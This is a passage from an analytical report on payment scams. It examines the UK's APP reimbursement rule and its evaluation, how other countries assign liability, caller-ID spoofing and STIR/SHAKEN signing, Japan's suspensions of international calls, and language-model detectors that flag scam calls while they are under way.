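A firm can also refuse to repay a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can't use this exception, or deduct the excess, if a vulnerability made it much harder for the customer to protect herself.

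Firms interpret these exceptions differently. On average they rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution, but one firm rejected 28% by value, and most of the larger ones rejected fewer than 1%. The share of claims in which firms classed the customer as vulnerable ranged from 2% at one firm to 38% at another. If Helen clicked past a warning, her chance of a refund could therefore depend on where she banks.

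The cap on repayments has affected few claims so far. The PSR first proposed £415,000, then cut it to £85,000 shortly before the rule took effect. Only 108 otherwise repayable claims exceeded £85,000 in the first year. A £415,000 cap would have given victims another £4.9 million, though this figure will grow as more people discover they lost money to large investment scams.

### Why should liability change what banks do?

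Under the earlier voluntary code, sending banks that had signed up usually paid the refund. The receiving bank generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for mule accounts.

The table shows estimates of how much each £1 of scam losses costs a bank in refunds. The estimates use Frontier Economics' average refund rates for the periods before and after the rule, and assume that receiving banks now always pay their half.

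| Bank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the money, had signed the code | 64p | about 37p |
| Sent the money, had not signed | 16p | about 18p |
| Received the money | almost nothing | about 33p |

The averages include some losses the rule doesn't cover, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, so the cost of covered losses to sending banks outside the code probably rose by more than the table shows. Receiving banks still saw the clearest change. The rule may even have given banks that had signed the code less financial reason to stop outgoing payments, because the receiving bank now pays half.

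Suppose a bank can spend £600,000 a year on software that keeps £2 million of scam money out of mule accounts. Before the rule, this would have saved the bank almost nothing in refunds. If victims now recover 65% of their losses and the bank pays half, it saves £650,000, which is more than the software costs. But a £1 million system with the same effect would still lose the bank money, even though it would prevent losses worth twice its cost. Splitting liability gives both the sending and receiving banks a reason to prevent fraud, but neither bears the full cost of failing to do so.

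Some firms did strengthen their fraud controls in response to the rule. One that hadn't signed the code told Frontier Economics that the new liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It introduced new detection models and payment holds, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. A bank that had signed said that without the rule, it wouldn't have made major changes to its controls on mule accounts at the time.

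### Did fraud fall?

The main evidence is the July 2026 evaluation by Frontier Economics. It estimates the amount stolen by scaling up data from 19 firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments transactions, to the whole market. It compares the period from April through December 2023 with the period from October 2024 through September 2025, and treats the months between as a transition because firms already knew the rule was coming.

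Fraud in these data peaks every summer, so a simple comparison of averages could mislead. Frontier Economics instead used a regression, which in words is:

monthly losses = 2023 level + transition effect + effect after the rule + separate adjustments for June, July, August and September + unexplained variation

The estimated fall after the rule was £6.1 million a month (21%), or £73 million a year. Using other transition periods and seasonal adjustments gave estimates between £5.5 million and £7.7 million a month.

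The fall is highly statistically significant, meaning that random month-to-month variation would be very unlikely to produce it. But statistical significance doesn't establish what caused the fall. The data cover only 30 months, and the 2023 period has no January, February or March, so the model's estimate of a normal year is based on little data.

Losses per £1 million sent over Faster Payments also fell 36%, from £181 to £116. This drop is steeper than the 21% fall in total losses because people sent more money, so the 21% figure better reflects how much less criminals stole.

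The average number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, but the number began rising again during the year and reached 44,600 by June 2025, more than at the 2023 peak. Most of the increase came from purchase scams, with some from advance-fee scams, in which victims pay a fee to receive money or goods that never arrive. Criminals also seem to have split some thefts into more payments.

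Firms repaid 65% of victims' losses after the rule took effect, up from 54%. The PSR reports 88%, but that figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because some firms' customers lose more money in ways the rule doesn't cover, and partly because firms record claims differently.

### Was the rule the cause?

The best evidence that the rule reduced fraud is that the firms with the worst records improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. The pattern was similar for outgoing fraud, which the worst five firms cut by 43% to 88%, while changes at the best five ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise.

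But some of this improvement would probably have happened without a rule change, because firms at the extremes tend to move back towards the average. If a gang found a weakness at one small bank in 2023, for example, that bank would look terrible that year and much better once it fixed the problem.

Frontier Economics could use the data it already has to test whether the worst-ranked firms improved only because a temporary bad spell ended. It could rank firms by their fraud rates in April to June 2023, then measure each firm's improvement from a baseline of July to December 2023. A temporary bad spell in spring would then affect a firm's ranking but not its baseline. If the worst-ranked firms still improved the most, the case that the rule reduces fraud would be much stronger.

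Other controls changed at about the same time. In the month the rule began, banks also gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer, and payee-name checks spread to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. The financial regulator was also pressing firms to find mule accounts. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff had been falling since 2021, so the rule can't have started that decline.

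Fraud might instead have risen without the rule, as more people paid online and criminals got better AI tools. In that case, the rule prevented more than £73 million of fraud a year. The rule probably reduced fraud, since firms changed their controls where it gave them new costs, but we can't tell from the evidence how much of the 21% fall it caused.

### Why did UK Finance report a rise?

UK Finance reported a 19% rise in APP losses for 2025, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the evaluation, because UK Finance counts scams when banks close the claims, not when victims pay.

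Suppose victims report investment scams a year after paying, and all other scams in the year they pay. Victims lost £40 million to investment scams in the year before the table begins.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other scams | £60m | £50m |
| Investment scams, by date of payment | £100m | £70m |
| Investment scams, by date of claim | £40m | £100m |
| **Total by date of payment** | **£160m** | **£120m** |
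| **Total by date of claim** | **£100m** | **£150m** |

Criminals stole 25% less in the second year, but claims rose by 50% because victims were only then discovering the first year's investment scams.

Investment scams also dominate the real figures, accounting for £113.7 million of the £116.7 million rise in total losses in the UK Finance series between 2023 and 2025. Many of the victims who claimed in 2025 will have paid before the rule existed.

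Responding to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) reasonably objected that payment dates alone give an incomplete picture because they miss scams that victims haven't yet discovered. To compare the two periods on the same basis, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months, about 80% of the reported value in the 2023 period. The cut-off doesn't by itself create a false fall in losses, since it applies to both periods. But it means the evaluation provides little evidence about investment scams, the largest category of loss. The comparison would also be misleading if criminals had learned to keep victims fooled for longer.

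Investment scams don't explain the whole disagreement, though. When Frontier Economics left them out and dated losses in its own data by when victims claimed, losses were still 20% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the second half of 2023. That figure may be too high, because it assumes losses in October to December matched those in July to September, when fraud is usually near its peak. But UK Finance also found that losses to purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025 and losses to advance-fee scams by 65%. Buyers usually notice quickly when goods don't arrive, so much of this increase probably reflects recent thefts.

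Most likely, fraud fell around the time the rule began, and some kinds were rising again by mid-2025. Repeating the evaluation in 2027, giving victims at least 18 months to report, would show whether investment scams fell too.

### Where might the fraud have gone?

International transfers are the most worrying sign of displacement. Consumers' losses on them were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, but Frontier Economics estimated that they then rose by £39 million, to £60 million in 2025. The number of scam payments abroad nearly quadrupled, from 3,302 to 12,312, according to UK Finance. The rise began in 2024, as firms were preparing for the rule, which is consistent with displacement. The banks' new controls may also have caught some international scams, which would hide part of any shift.

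Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. But they were already rising before the PSR finalised the rule, and their value fell slightly after it took effect. Most firms also included these payments in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting the whole increase from the benefit would involve double counting.

A smaller but growing gap is that the rule doesn't cover transfers between two accounts at the same bank, because they don't travel over Faster Payments. Scam payments of this kind rose from 1,646 in 2023 to 17,959 in 2025, though losses were only £9.2 million. Since one bank holds both accounts, it should be better placed than anyone to spot the mule. Extending the rule to these transfers would be an easy improvement.

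A shift to cash, gold or gift cards, which matter more for coercive fraud, would not show up in any of these figures. Helen's bank may save £2,450 by stopping her £5,000 transfer, but it saves nothing if a teller stops her £3,000 withdrawal. The rule therefore gives banks less reason to pay for staff who might stop her at the counter than for software that checks payments in her app.

### Is it worth the cost?

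Frontier Economics compared the £73 million fall in fraud with £44 million to £56 million a year in extra costs for firms, mostly for preventing fraud and handling claims. This leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from the victim to the banks without reducing it. Total refunds hardly changed anyway, since banks repaid a larger share of a smaller amount.

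The result depends on what else we count. If scams that victims hadn't yet reported fell at the same rate, the benefit is £18 million higher. If the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, the benefit is £39 million lower. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million.

It also leaves out the cost of interrupting genuine payments, which the PSR had predicted would be £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that too gives a range from a net cost of £29 million to a net benefit of £2 million. On pessimistic assumptions about displacement, then, the rule may roughly break even in purely financial terms.

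The case for making banks repay victims looks stronger once we count distress. Frontier Economics estimates that there were 34,800 fewer scams a year, and in a PSR survey 85% of victims reported lasting effects, such as anxiety or less trust in other people. If we value the distress avoided at an illustrative £500 per scam, that adds about £17 million a year to the benefits.

#### More interrupted payments

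Payment firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions and holds, mainly for riskier payments. One said it had frozen more payments than ever. People don't seem to have abandoned Faster Payments as a result, since the number of transactions grew by 12% in the rule's first year.

A total like that can hide serious harm to a few people. One consumer organisation described a woman whose bank froze her account even though she could barely leave home and depended on online banking. Firms also have more reason to close accounts they only suspect of handling scam money, because they now pay refunds for mule accounts and earn little from honest customers with small balances.

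#### Do refunds make people careless?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else will bear the loss. One payment firm complained that customers have no reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook Marketplace if the bank will refund them.

There is little sign so far that the prospect of a refund makes customers less careful. But only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement rule in January 2025, so most could not have changed their behaviour because of it. Repeat claims were already rising before the rule and did not rise faster afterwards. Carelessness could still grow as more people learn about the rule, because 53% of people who had already received a refund were confident of getting another, compared with 25% of people who had never been scammed. A bank could test this by telling a random group of customers about their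 refund rights and checking whether they heed fewer warnings than other customers.

False claims are a separate risk. In data from 18 firms, suspected false claims rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, but all of the increase came from the medium and large firms that hadn't signed the earlier code. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims, by value, as false. They may be missing some, because a first false claim is hard to disprove within five days.

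Moral hazard should matter least in coercive fraud. Helen would pay to save her daughter whether or not she expected the money back. A caller might still persuade a less certain victim by assuring her that the bank will refund her if anything goes wrong.

### Are people who pay under threat covered?

Under the PSR's definition, someone must have used a fraudulent or dishonest act to "manipulate, deceive or persuade" the customer into paying. The money must also have gone to someone the customer didn't intend to pay, or been sent "not for the purpose the consumer intended".

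Someone deceived by a fake police officer or bank employee should usually meet both tests, however frightened she was. UK Finance reports that victims of these impersonation scams got back about 80% of their losses in 2025, compared with 48% for investment scams. Impersonation victims had already recovered 78% in 2023, so the rule has made little difference to the share they recover on average.

Helen's case is less certain, but it is stronger than it would have been under the voluntary code, because the new definition depends only on what purpose she intended, not on whether it was legitimate.

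Blackmail with real pictures is a harder case. The word "persuade" might cover a threat, and the victim could argue that he paid for a promise of silence the blackmailer never meant to keep. But he would probably struggle to win that argument, given the ombudsman's view that the £800 payment under threat of violence was extortion.

Even if the rule covered a blackmailed teenager, he might get nothing back, because his small payments could total less than the £100 excess. He would avoid the excess only if the bank treated him as vulnerable or chose not to charge it.

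The PSR could remove the doubt by stating that the rule covers payments made under threat. Brazil's refund mechanism for Pix already covers them. The main objection is that a bank can't easily check a claim of blackmail, especially if the victim has deleted the messages out of shame. Requiring a police report would help, but it would deter the victims who most want privacy.

### Who pays in other countries?

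Britain is unusual in making banks repay victims of so many kinds of scam, even when the bank was not at fault. The table shows how the main alternatives would treat Helen's £5,000 transfer.

| Place | Status | When must a firm pay? | Would Helen get her money back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | In force since October 2024 | Most domestic APP scams, whoever was at fault | Probably, less any excess |
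| EU | Provisional agreement in November 2025, with a long lead time before it applies | Someone impersonated the customer's bank, or the bank lacked required controls | Only if her bank's controls fell short |
| Australia | Act passed in February 2025, with duties phased in by industry | A firm broke its duties to prevent scams | Only if she could show a breach |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Certain phishing scams in which the criminal makes the payment | No |
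| US | No general federal duty to refund authorised transfers | Unauthorised transfers | Usually not |

The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would help victims of "safe account" scams much more than victims of fake kidnappings, because it guarantees refunds only when the caller poses as the customer's bank. Banks will have well over a year to prepare after the law is formally in place, so it can't have affected fraud in 2026.

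Australia's Scams Prevention Framework requires firms in industries the government selects to take reasonable steps against scams, with heavy fines for those that don't. It doesn't guarantee refunds, but victims can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties. Someone like Helen would struggle to prove that her bank should have stopped her, because she doesn't know what its software detected that morning.

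One advantage of fault-based rules is that a bank with good controls doesn't pay for scams it couldn't have caught. But these rules encourage banks to do no more than the written standard requires. A bank that must refund victims regardless of fault will keep looking for controls that work, including ones no regulator has thought of, though it may also block more honest customers.

American law treats deception and force differently. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits customers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if a scammer tricked the customer into making it herself. The official commentary on the rules does treat a cash-machine transaction as unauthorised if someone forced the customer to make it. An American forced at knifepoint to use a cash machine therefore has protection that Helen would lack. In Britain, the victim of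 a lie has a stronger claim under the APP rule than the victim of a real threat. Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund some victims of impostors.

#### Should phone companies and online platforms pay too?

British banks object that they are the only industry that must repay victims, though most scams start elsewhere. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute money and online marketplaces to verify sellers. Banks would save money if others paid, but the argument has merit because a social network can remove a fake investment advert before thousands of people see it, while banks have to catch each victim's payment separately.

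Other places are starting to spread the cost beyond banks. Under the EU's plan, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate the bank that repaid the victim. Australia's law can make banks, telecoms firms and platforms share compensation. Under Singapore's rules for phishing losses, the bank pays if it failed in its duties. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed, for instance by not blocking texts with a fake sender name, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

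Platform liability would do little for Helen, whose caller reached her by phone. Phone company liability matters more for coercive fraud, but making phone companies pay for every scam call would be hard to justify, since they can't hear what the caller says. Making them pay when they connect a call from a faked number that they could and should have blocked would be fairer.

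## Can phone carriers stop the calls?

A carrier's options for dealing with the call to Helen depend on what it can check in the few seconds before her phone rings. It may be able to find out where the call came from and whether the caller has the right to use the number shown on her screen. It can also block whole categories of calls that she has said she doesn't want.

### How does a caller fake a number?

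When someone makes a call, their carrier sends a message to set it up, often through several other carriers. The message includes a field for the caller's number, and the receiving phone displays whatever is in that field. Helen's caller only needed to find a phone service that let him enter Anna's number, and he could make her name appear without breaking into her phone.

*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither of the two main systems for setting up calls checks this field. The older one dates from 1970, and its designers assumed that only trusted carriers would connect calls, which is no longer true. An official American database listed 10,872 phone companies in April 2026, according to *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator.

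Carriers can't block every call that displays a number other than the caller's own, because some of these calls are legitimate. For example, a business may display its main number when an employee calls from another line.

### How do carriers sign a call?

American and Canadian carriers have had to introduce a system called STIR/SHAKEN since 2021. It adds a digital signature to each call, so that the receiving carrier can check who vouched for the number. If Helen and Anna lived in Ohio, a genuine call from Anna would work like this:

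1. Anna dials, and her carrier confirms that she is its customer and that the number is hers.
2. Her carrier creates a short record containing the number, its own name and a grade of A, B or C, and signs it with a secret key.
3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. Helen's carrier uses a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
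5. Helen's carrier uses the result, along with other evidence, to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

A carrier gives a call an A when it knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, a B when it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right, and a C when it has no relationship with the caller, as with most calls arriving from abroad.

Even a correct A-level attestation covers only the customer and the number. The carrier doesn't check whose voice is on the call or why the customer is calling, so a criminal using a phone he bought legitimately would correctly receive an A.

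### Why hasn't signing stopped scam calls?

Many signatures are lost before a call reaches the final carrier. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, based on calls received by more than a hundred of its customers, found that 41% of calls still had a signature at that point, and 28% had A-level attestation. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, attributes the losses to older parts of the phone network that can't carry signatures (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*). *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) describes a proposal for carriers to send the signatures separately over the internet.

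The gap is widest among small carriers. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Helen's carrier therefore can't treat a missing signature as proof that a call is fake. If TransNexus's customers had blocked every unsigned call, they would have blocked 59% of their calls.

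Carriers also give high grades to calls that show faked numbers. Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 of the fake Biden calls because it relied on its customer's word that the customer was allowed to use the numbers. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B.

The FCC also cites a figure from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, that 48% of illegal calls have an A. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all illegal calls or only of signed ones. If it covers all illegal calls, they get an A more often than calls overall, 28% of which had one in TransNexus's data. If it covers only signed illegal calls, they get an A less often than signed calls overall, 69% of which had one in the same data. Either way, an A is weak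 evidence that a call is legitimate.

Some bad grades are due to confusion. A carrier may sell its service to a reseller and never learn who is making the calls. But carriers also earn money from traffic, so some have little reason to ask. According to STI-GA's *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), the body that issues permission to sign is an industry organisation whose scheme includes more than 1,900 providers. The body told the FCC that it had never, on its own initiative, permanently removed a provider for signing calls wrongly, only for failing to pay fees or supply revenue data.

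#### What happened to American calls and losses?

US figures offer little evidence that call signing has reduced fraud. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the most since 2019. Complaints to the national Do Not Call registry rose from 2.09 million in 2024 to more than 2.6 million in 2025. The share about robocalls rose from 53% to 61%, which implies that robocall complaints increased by about 44%, from 1.1 million to 1.6 million. Complaints were still well below their 2017 peak, however, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026). Americans reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835, higher than for any other contact method.

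All these figures might have been worse without call signing. Signing also helps investigators trace a call back to the carrier that let it in, a benefit the figures don't measure. INCOMPAS and CCA's *Joint Comments Stir Shaken Triennial Review* (2025) notes that the FCC chose to judge the system by how well it authenticates numbers. That is a reasonable engineering test, but a system could pass it without preventing any losses.

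Robocalls are also a poor proxy for coercive fraud. A robocall plays a recording or an artificial voice, often to thousands of people. The fake tax officials near Mumbai used robocalls, but someone faking a kidnapping may dial a few families himself.

In May 2026, the FCC proposed making carriers investigate the companies that send them calls, and forbidding them to accept unsigned calls over internet connections. The investigations look more promising, because one analysis submitted to the FCC found that 25 carriers handled 80% of the illegal calls it covered. If that is roughly right, regulators could stop more illegal calls by cutting off a few dozen companies than by improving the paperwork of thousands, though the owners would try to return under new names. The main requirements would take effect at least a year after the FCC adopts them, so there are no results yet.

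### Blocking false numbers at the border

A carrier can stop some faked calls without any signature. A call from abroad that shows a British landline number is suspicious, because a landline is fixed in one place. The carrier can block the call unless it knows of a good reason for the number, such as a British bank with a call centre in India.

Mobile numbers are harder, because Anna might really be ringing from Spain. The carrier has to ask her network whether her phone is abroad, and Finland requires its carriers to make this kind of check. It would work very well against Helen's caller if he were overseas, since Anna's phone was in Leeds and her network could have confirmed that before Helen heard anything. The check wouldn't stop him if he had routed the call through a careless British carrier.

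Texts need a different control, because a sender can often replace the number with a name. A text labelled with a bank's name may then appear among the bank's real messages. Singapore requires organisations to register the names they use, and messages from unregistered names arrive marked as likely scams. Australia has also set up a register. These registers should help against texts like the one that began Moses Harmon's ordeal, but only if the criminal uses the bank's name as the sender. A criminal can still text from an ordinary mobile number and write "This is Wells Fargo" in the message.

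Singapore's text register was already several years old by 2026, so newer measures are a more likely explanation for that year's fall in losses to scammers posing as officials.

### What does a count of blocked calls measure?

Carriers block millions of calls. Altwlkany and colleagues report that since 19 November 2025, Italian operators have rejected a daily average of 7.5 million foreign calls disguised with Italian numbers. Telefónica blocks almost half a million spam or fraudulent calls a day in Spain, and SK Telecom blocked 250 million in South Korea in 2025. In Britain, O2 flags more than 50 million suspected scam calls a month, but this only warns customers and doesn't stop the calls.

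We can't use any of these counts to estimate how much fraud the operators prevent without knowing how many of the calls would have led someone to pay. Italy's rate comes to about 2.7 billion calls a year. If one in 10,000 would have led to a loss, the operators prevent 274,000 frauds a year, or about 2,700 if it is one in a million. We can't tell from the count which is closer, and many of the calls may have been telemarketing.

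The number of blocked calls can also rise for bad reasons. A machine that can't get through may dial again from another number, so one campaign can produce millions of blocked calls. If criminals double their calls and the carrier's filter stays the same, the carrier blocks twice as many, but twice as many also get through. The calls that matter most for coercive fraud barely affect the total. Blocking one call to Helen would have saved £8,000, but it would have counted the same as blocking a recorded message about car insurance.

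Carriers could work with banks to measure how much fraud they prevent. O2, for instance, could switch on its warnings for a random half of its customers, and banks could report how much each half lost to scams over the next six months, without naming anyone. Scam losses are rare and vary widely, so the trial would need millions of customers, which a large carrier has.

### Did Japan's international-call suspensions work?

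Japan is a useful test because its fraudsters relied heavily on foreign numbers. In April 2025, the government told phone companies to do more about scam calls from abroad, and the next month police began a national campaign to persuade people to suspend international calls. A central office handles requests from landline customers, and carriers now ask customers about international calls when they change contracts. The Cabinet Secretariat reports about 480,000 suspensions in 2025, roughly seven times the 2024 total.

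Suspending calls from abroad has a great advantage over warning people about them. The calls never arrive, so nobody has to make a good decision while frightened. Most people who rarely get such calls would lose little. A family with a daughter in Australia would lose more, though she could call through an app.

The Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department counts the numbers it identifies behind scam calls. It leaves out calls with withheld or unknown numbers.

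| Type of number | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 11,234 (71%) | 16,518 (78%) | 4,774 (68%) |
| Mobile | 349 (2%) | 2,559 (12%) | 1,464 (21%) |
| Internet phone | 2,024 (13%) | 1,366 (6%) | 602 (9%) |
| Landline | 2,246 (14%) | 850 (4%) | 196 (3%) |
| Total | 15,853 | 21,293 | 7,006 |

(The four counts for 2026 add up to 30 more than the published total, which is too small a discrepancy to matter here.)

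Most of the recent jump in the mobile share comes from a fall in international numbers. Compared with an average half-year in 2025, international numbers fell by about 3,500 in the first half of 2026, while mobile numbers rose by only about 180. The larger mobile share is therefore weak evidence that criminals who could no longer get through from abroad bought Japanese phones instead.

The choice of baseline matters a lot, though. Compared with an average half-year in 2024, international numbers were down by about 840 and mobile numbers were up by about 1,290. The big jump in mobile numbers came in 2025, when international numbers were also rising, so criminals seem to have added domestic phones that year rather than replaced foreign ones. Half-yearly figures for 2025 would help show whether the jump came before or after the suspensions.

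#### Fewer suspicious calls

Tokyo residents reported 16,756 suspicious calls in the first half of 2026. That was 43% fewer than the exceptionally high 29,460 reported a year earlier, but 18% more than the 14,241 reported in the first half of 2024.

The monthly figures are also less encouraging than the total. Reports peaked at 5,946 in March 2025, before the suspension campaign began, and fell to 2,158 in January 2026. By June they had risen to 3,591, the highest since October. Fake police cases followed a similar path, rising from 86 in February to 161 in June. The high June figures could be chance, or criminals may have found a way around the new obstacles.

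The suspensions probably explain only part of the fall. Japan has tens of millions of landlines, so the 480,000 suspensions covered only a small share of them. They could still have had a larger effect if the people most likely to be called signed up. But many victims of fake police scams are in their twenties and thirties, and the suspensions don't protect people who have no landline.

For mobile phones, police recommend two free apps that block or warn about numbers already used in scams. People had downloaded them 1,142,800 times by the end of May 2026. The apps rely on lists of these numbers, so they work best when criminals reuse a number. They can't detect a number's first scam call.

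#### Did victims lose less?

Tokyo's losses to scammers posing as police fell, which is the best sign that something was working against phone fraud. But total fraud losses rose by 46%.

| Type of fraud | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake police | ¥11.7bn | ¥8.5bn |
| Investment and romance scams on social media | ¥8.5bn | ¥20.1bn |
| Everything else | ¥3.3bn | ¥5.9bn |

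Losses in the "everything else" row rose by ¥2.5 billion, which cancels out most of the fall in losses from fake police. Half of that increase came from fake bills, where losses more than doubled.

The much larger rise in investment and romance scams might be displacement, since a gang that can't reach people by phone can advertise on Instagram instead. I am cautious about blaming call blocking for the rise, because these scams make so much money that gangs had a strong reason to expand them anyway.

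Police could easily collect records that would help answer both questions. They could ask every fraud victim whether international calls were suspended on their line, and compare the answers with those of a sample of similar people who weren't defrauded. They could also check whether social-media scams rose fastest in the prefectures where most people had suspended international calls. If these scams rose just as fast elsewhere, displacement would be a less likely explanation.

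#### Identity checks for SIM cards

Japan is making it harder for criminals to get mobile numbers anonymously. Since April 2026, carriers selling a voice contract remotely have generally had to read the chip in the customer's identity document, which is much harder to forge than a photo of a card. Shops must do the same from April 2027. In May 2026, parliament passed a law requiring identity checks for data-only SIM cards, which will take effect within a year.

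Checks like these make a phone number more expensive, but criminals can still get one. Gangs already recruit people to open bank accounts in their own names, and they can recruit people to buy phones too. In its 2026 report on robocalls, TNS warned American carriers about another method, the SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and makes calls from abroad look like local mobile calls. Blocking international calls wouldn't stop them. Carriers can look for SIM cards that make hundreds of calls, receive none and never move, though a patient criminal can use each card less to avoid detection.

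### Do fewer British scams begin by phone?

UK Finance publishes the share of APP losses that began in each way, based on what victims told their banks.

| Where the scam began | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and texts | 45% | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| Online | 36% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
| Email | 12% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Other | 3% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Unknown | 4% | 11% | 18% | 24% |

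The growing unknown share may explain some of the fall for calls and texts. Applying the shares to total APP losses gives a rough idea of how much. Taken at face value, the shares imply that losses from calls and texts fell by 26%, from £218 million in 2022 to £161 million in 2025. If the unknown cases began in the same proportions as the known ones, the fall was only 7%, from £227 million to £212 million. If all the unknown losses in 2025 had begun with a call or text, losses from calls and texts would have risen. UK Finance warns that the figures aren't definitive, and they come from a subset of cases.

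Impersonation losses are a useful cross-check because they don't rely on these labels. Combined losses in the two impersonation categories fell by 48% between 2022 and 2025, from £177.6 million to £92.4 million. Many of these scams start with a call or text, so some of the fall in phone fraud is probably real.

Whether carriers deserve the credit is less clear. Calls and texts accounted for 18% of APP cases in 2022 and 17% in 2025, while the total number of cases rose by a fifth. These figures suggest that the number of successful phone scams didn't fall, and may have risen from about 37,000 to 42,000, while the average loss shrank. Better call blocking should reduce the number of victims, whereas smaller losses per victim fit better with banks having improved at stopping large payments.

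### When the caller moves to an app

Carriers can often observe only the first few minutes of a scam. Japan's fake police typically ring from abroad and then move the victim to a video call on LINE, the country's main messaging app, after which the carrier sees only internet data. A suspension still helps because it stops the first call, but it can't help with scams that don't involve a phone call. In Tokyo, 99% of the victims of social-media investment scams were dealing with the criminal on LINE by the time they lost their money, and most had first met him through an advert, a post or a direct message.

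When scammers call through an app, the app's owner has to stop them. Some apps in Japan warn users when they add a stranger as a contact, and police tell the companies which accounts were used in fraud so that they can suspend them. Suspensions need to be fast because an account is usually easier to replace than a phone line. If apps required a verified phone number for each account, scammers would need a number to open one, which would make SIM checks more useful.

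Moving to an app also gives the victim a chance to notice the fraud, because a real detective has no need to interrogate anyone on LINE. A warning about this could appear when an unknown caller starts a long video call, though the caller may have prepared an explanation.

### A cloned voice from a genuine number

A criminal can clone a voice without faking a number, and vice versa. Suppose Helen's caller buys a SIM card, rings from its real number and plays this in Anna's voice: "Mum, it's me, I've broken my phone and I'm borrowing a friend's." The call comes from inside the country, the number belongs to the person using it, and an American carrier would correctly give it an A. Every control in this section would let the call through, except perhaps a list of reported numbers if he had used this one before.

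Better controls on numbers could therefore make voice clones more useful to criminals. When Anna's name appeared on the screen, the caller only had to sob, because the victim already had good reason to think it was her. If carriers make that name hard to fake, criminals will have to rely more on the voice to convince the victim.

A trusted number could even increase the danger. If Helen's phone showed a green tick for an A, she might think the caller was honest. The FCC has proposed that carriers shouldn't show customers this grade unless they also show a verified name for the caller. A stranger's name would give Helen a reason to question the call, but the caller could claim to be borrowing a friend's phone.

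Forcing criminals to use real numbers is still worthwhile. A real number costs money, leads back to whoever bought it, and stops working once the carrier cuts it off. Forcing them to use one also removes the most convincing evidence that Anna was calling, because Helen would see an unfamiliar number. She could then ring Anna's usual number, which would still be in her contacts.

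## Can a scam be detected while the call is under way?

Helen's caller can get past phone-number controls by using a number he owns, but he still has to tell her what he wants. Software can listen for his demand, test whether "Anna's" voice is synthetic, or alert Helen's bank that she is on the phone while she pays.

### How does software follow a conversation?

The phone, or a computer on the carrier's network, turns the speech into text. A language model reads the text a piece at a time and estimates how likely the call is to be a scam. If the estimate passes a threshold, the phone shows a message, vibrates or makes a sound.

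Sim and Kim (2025), in *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision*, describe a simple version. They split a transcript into blocks, and a small language model scores each block from 0 to 10 using 11 written signs of a phone scam. The score for the call is an average in which longer blocks count for more:

call score = sum of (block score × block length) ÷ total length

Averaging the scores of all blocks is reasonable for a finished call but would work poorly on a live one. If four equal blocks of small talk score 0 and a fifth block with a ransom demand scores 10, the average is only 2. A live system should react to the latest blocks.

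Sim and Kim also point out that earlier detectors got near-perfect scores on easy tests, in which most of the innocent calls were everyday chats that nobody would mistake for a scam. They wrote 58 harder innocent calls, such as a real police officer summoning someone or a person telling a friend about a scam. Their small model did about as well on their tests as a detector based on the much larger GPT-4.

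### Can software see the demand coming?

The software in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) reads a scam call up to a given moment and predicts whether the scammer will ask for personal information, or for money, within his next one, three or five turns. An accurate prediction would let a bank prepare to block a payment before the victim tries to make it.

The data are 5,645 Chinese scam calls, all written by a language model. Two other models labelled each of the scammers' 35,340 turns by tactic, such as building trust, applying pressure or asking for money. The table gives average precision, which is high when software ranks the moments just before a demand for money above all others.

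| Software | Score for predicting a money demand in the next turn |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, without extra training | 0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, trained on these calls | 0.51 |
| The same, with tactic labels from other software | 0.30 |
| Small text-reading model, trained on these calls | 0.58 |
| The same, with tactic labels from other software | 0.60 |

GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, so its result of 0.07 is weak evidence of what current models could do without training. The drop from 0.51 to 0.30 matters more. The labelling software often mislabelled the rare turns containing a request for money, and the larger model relied too heavily on those labels.

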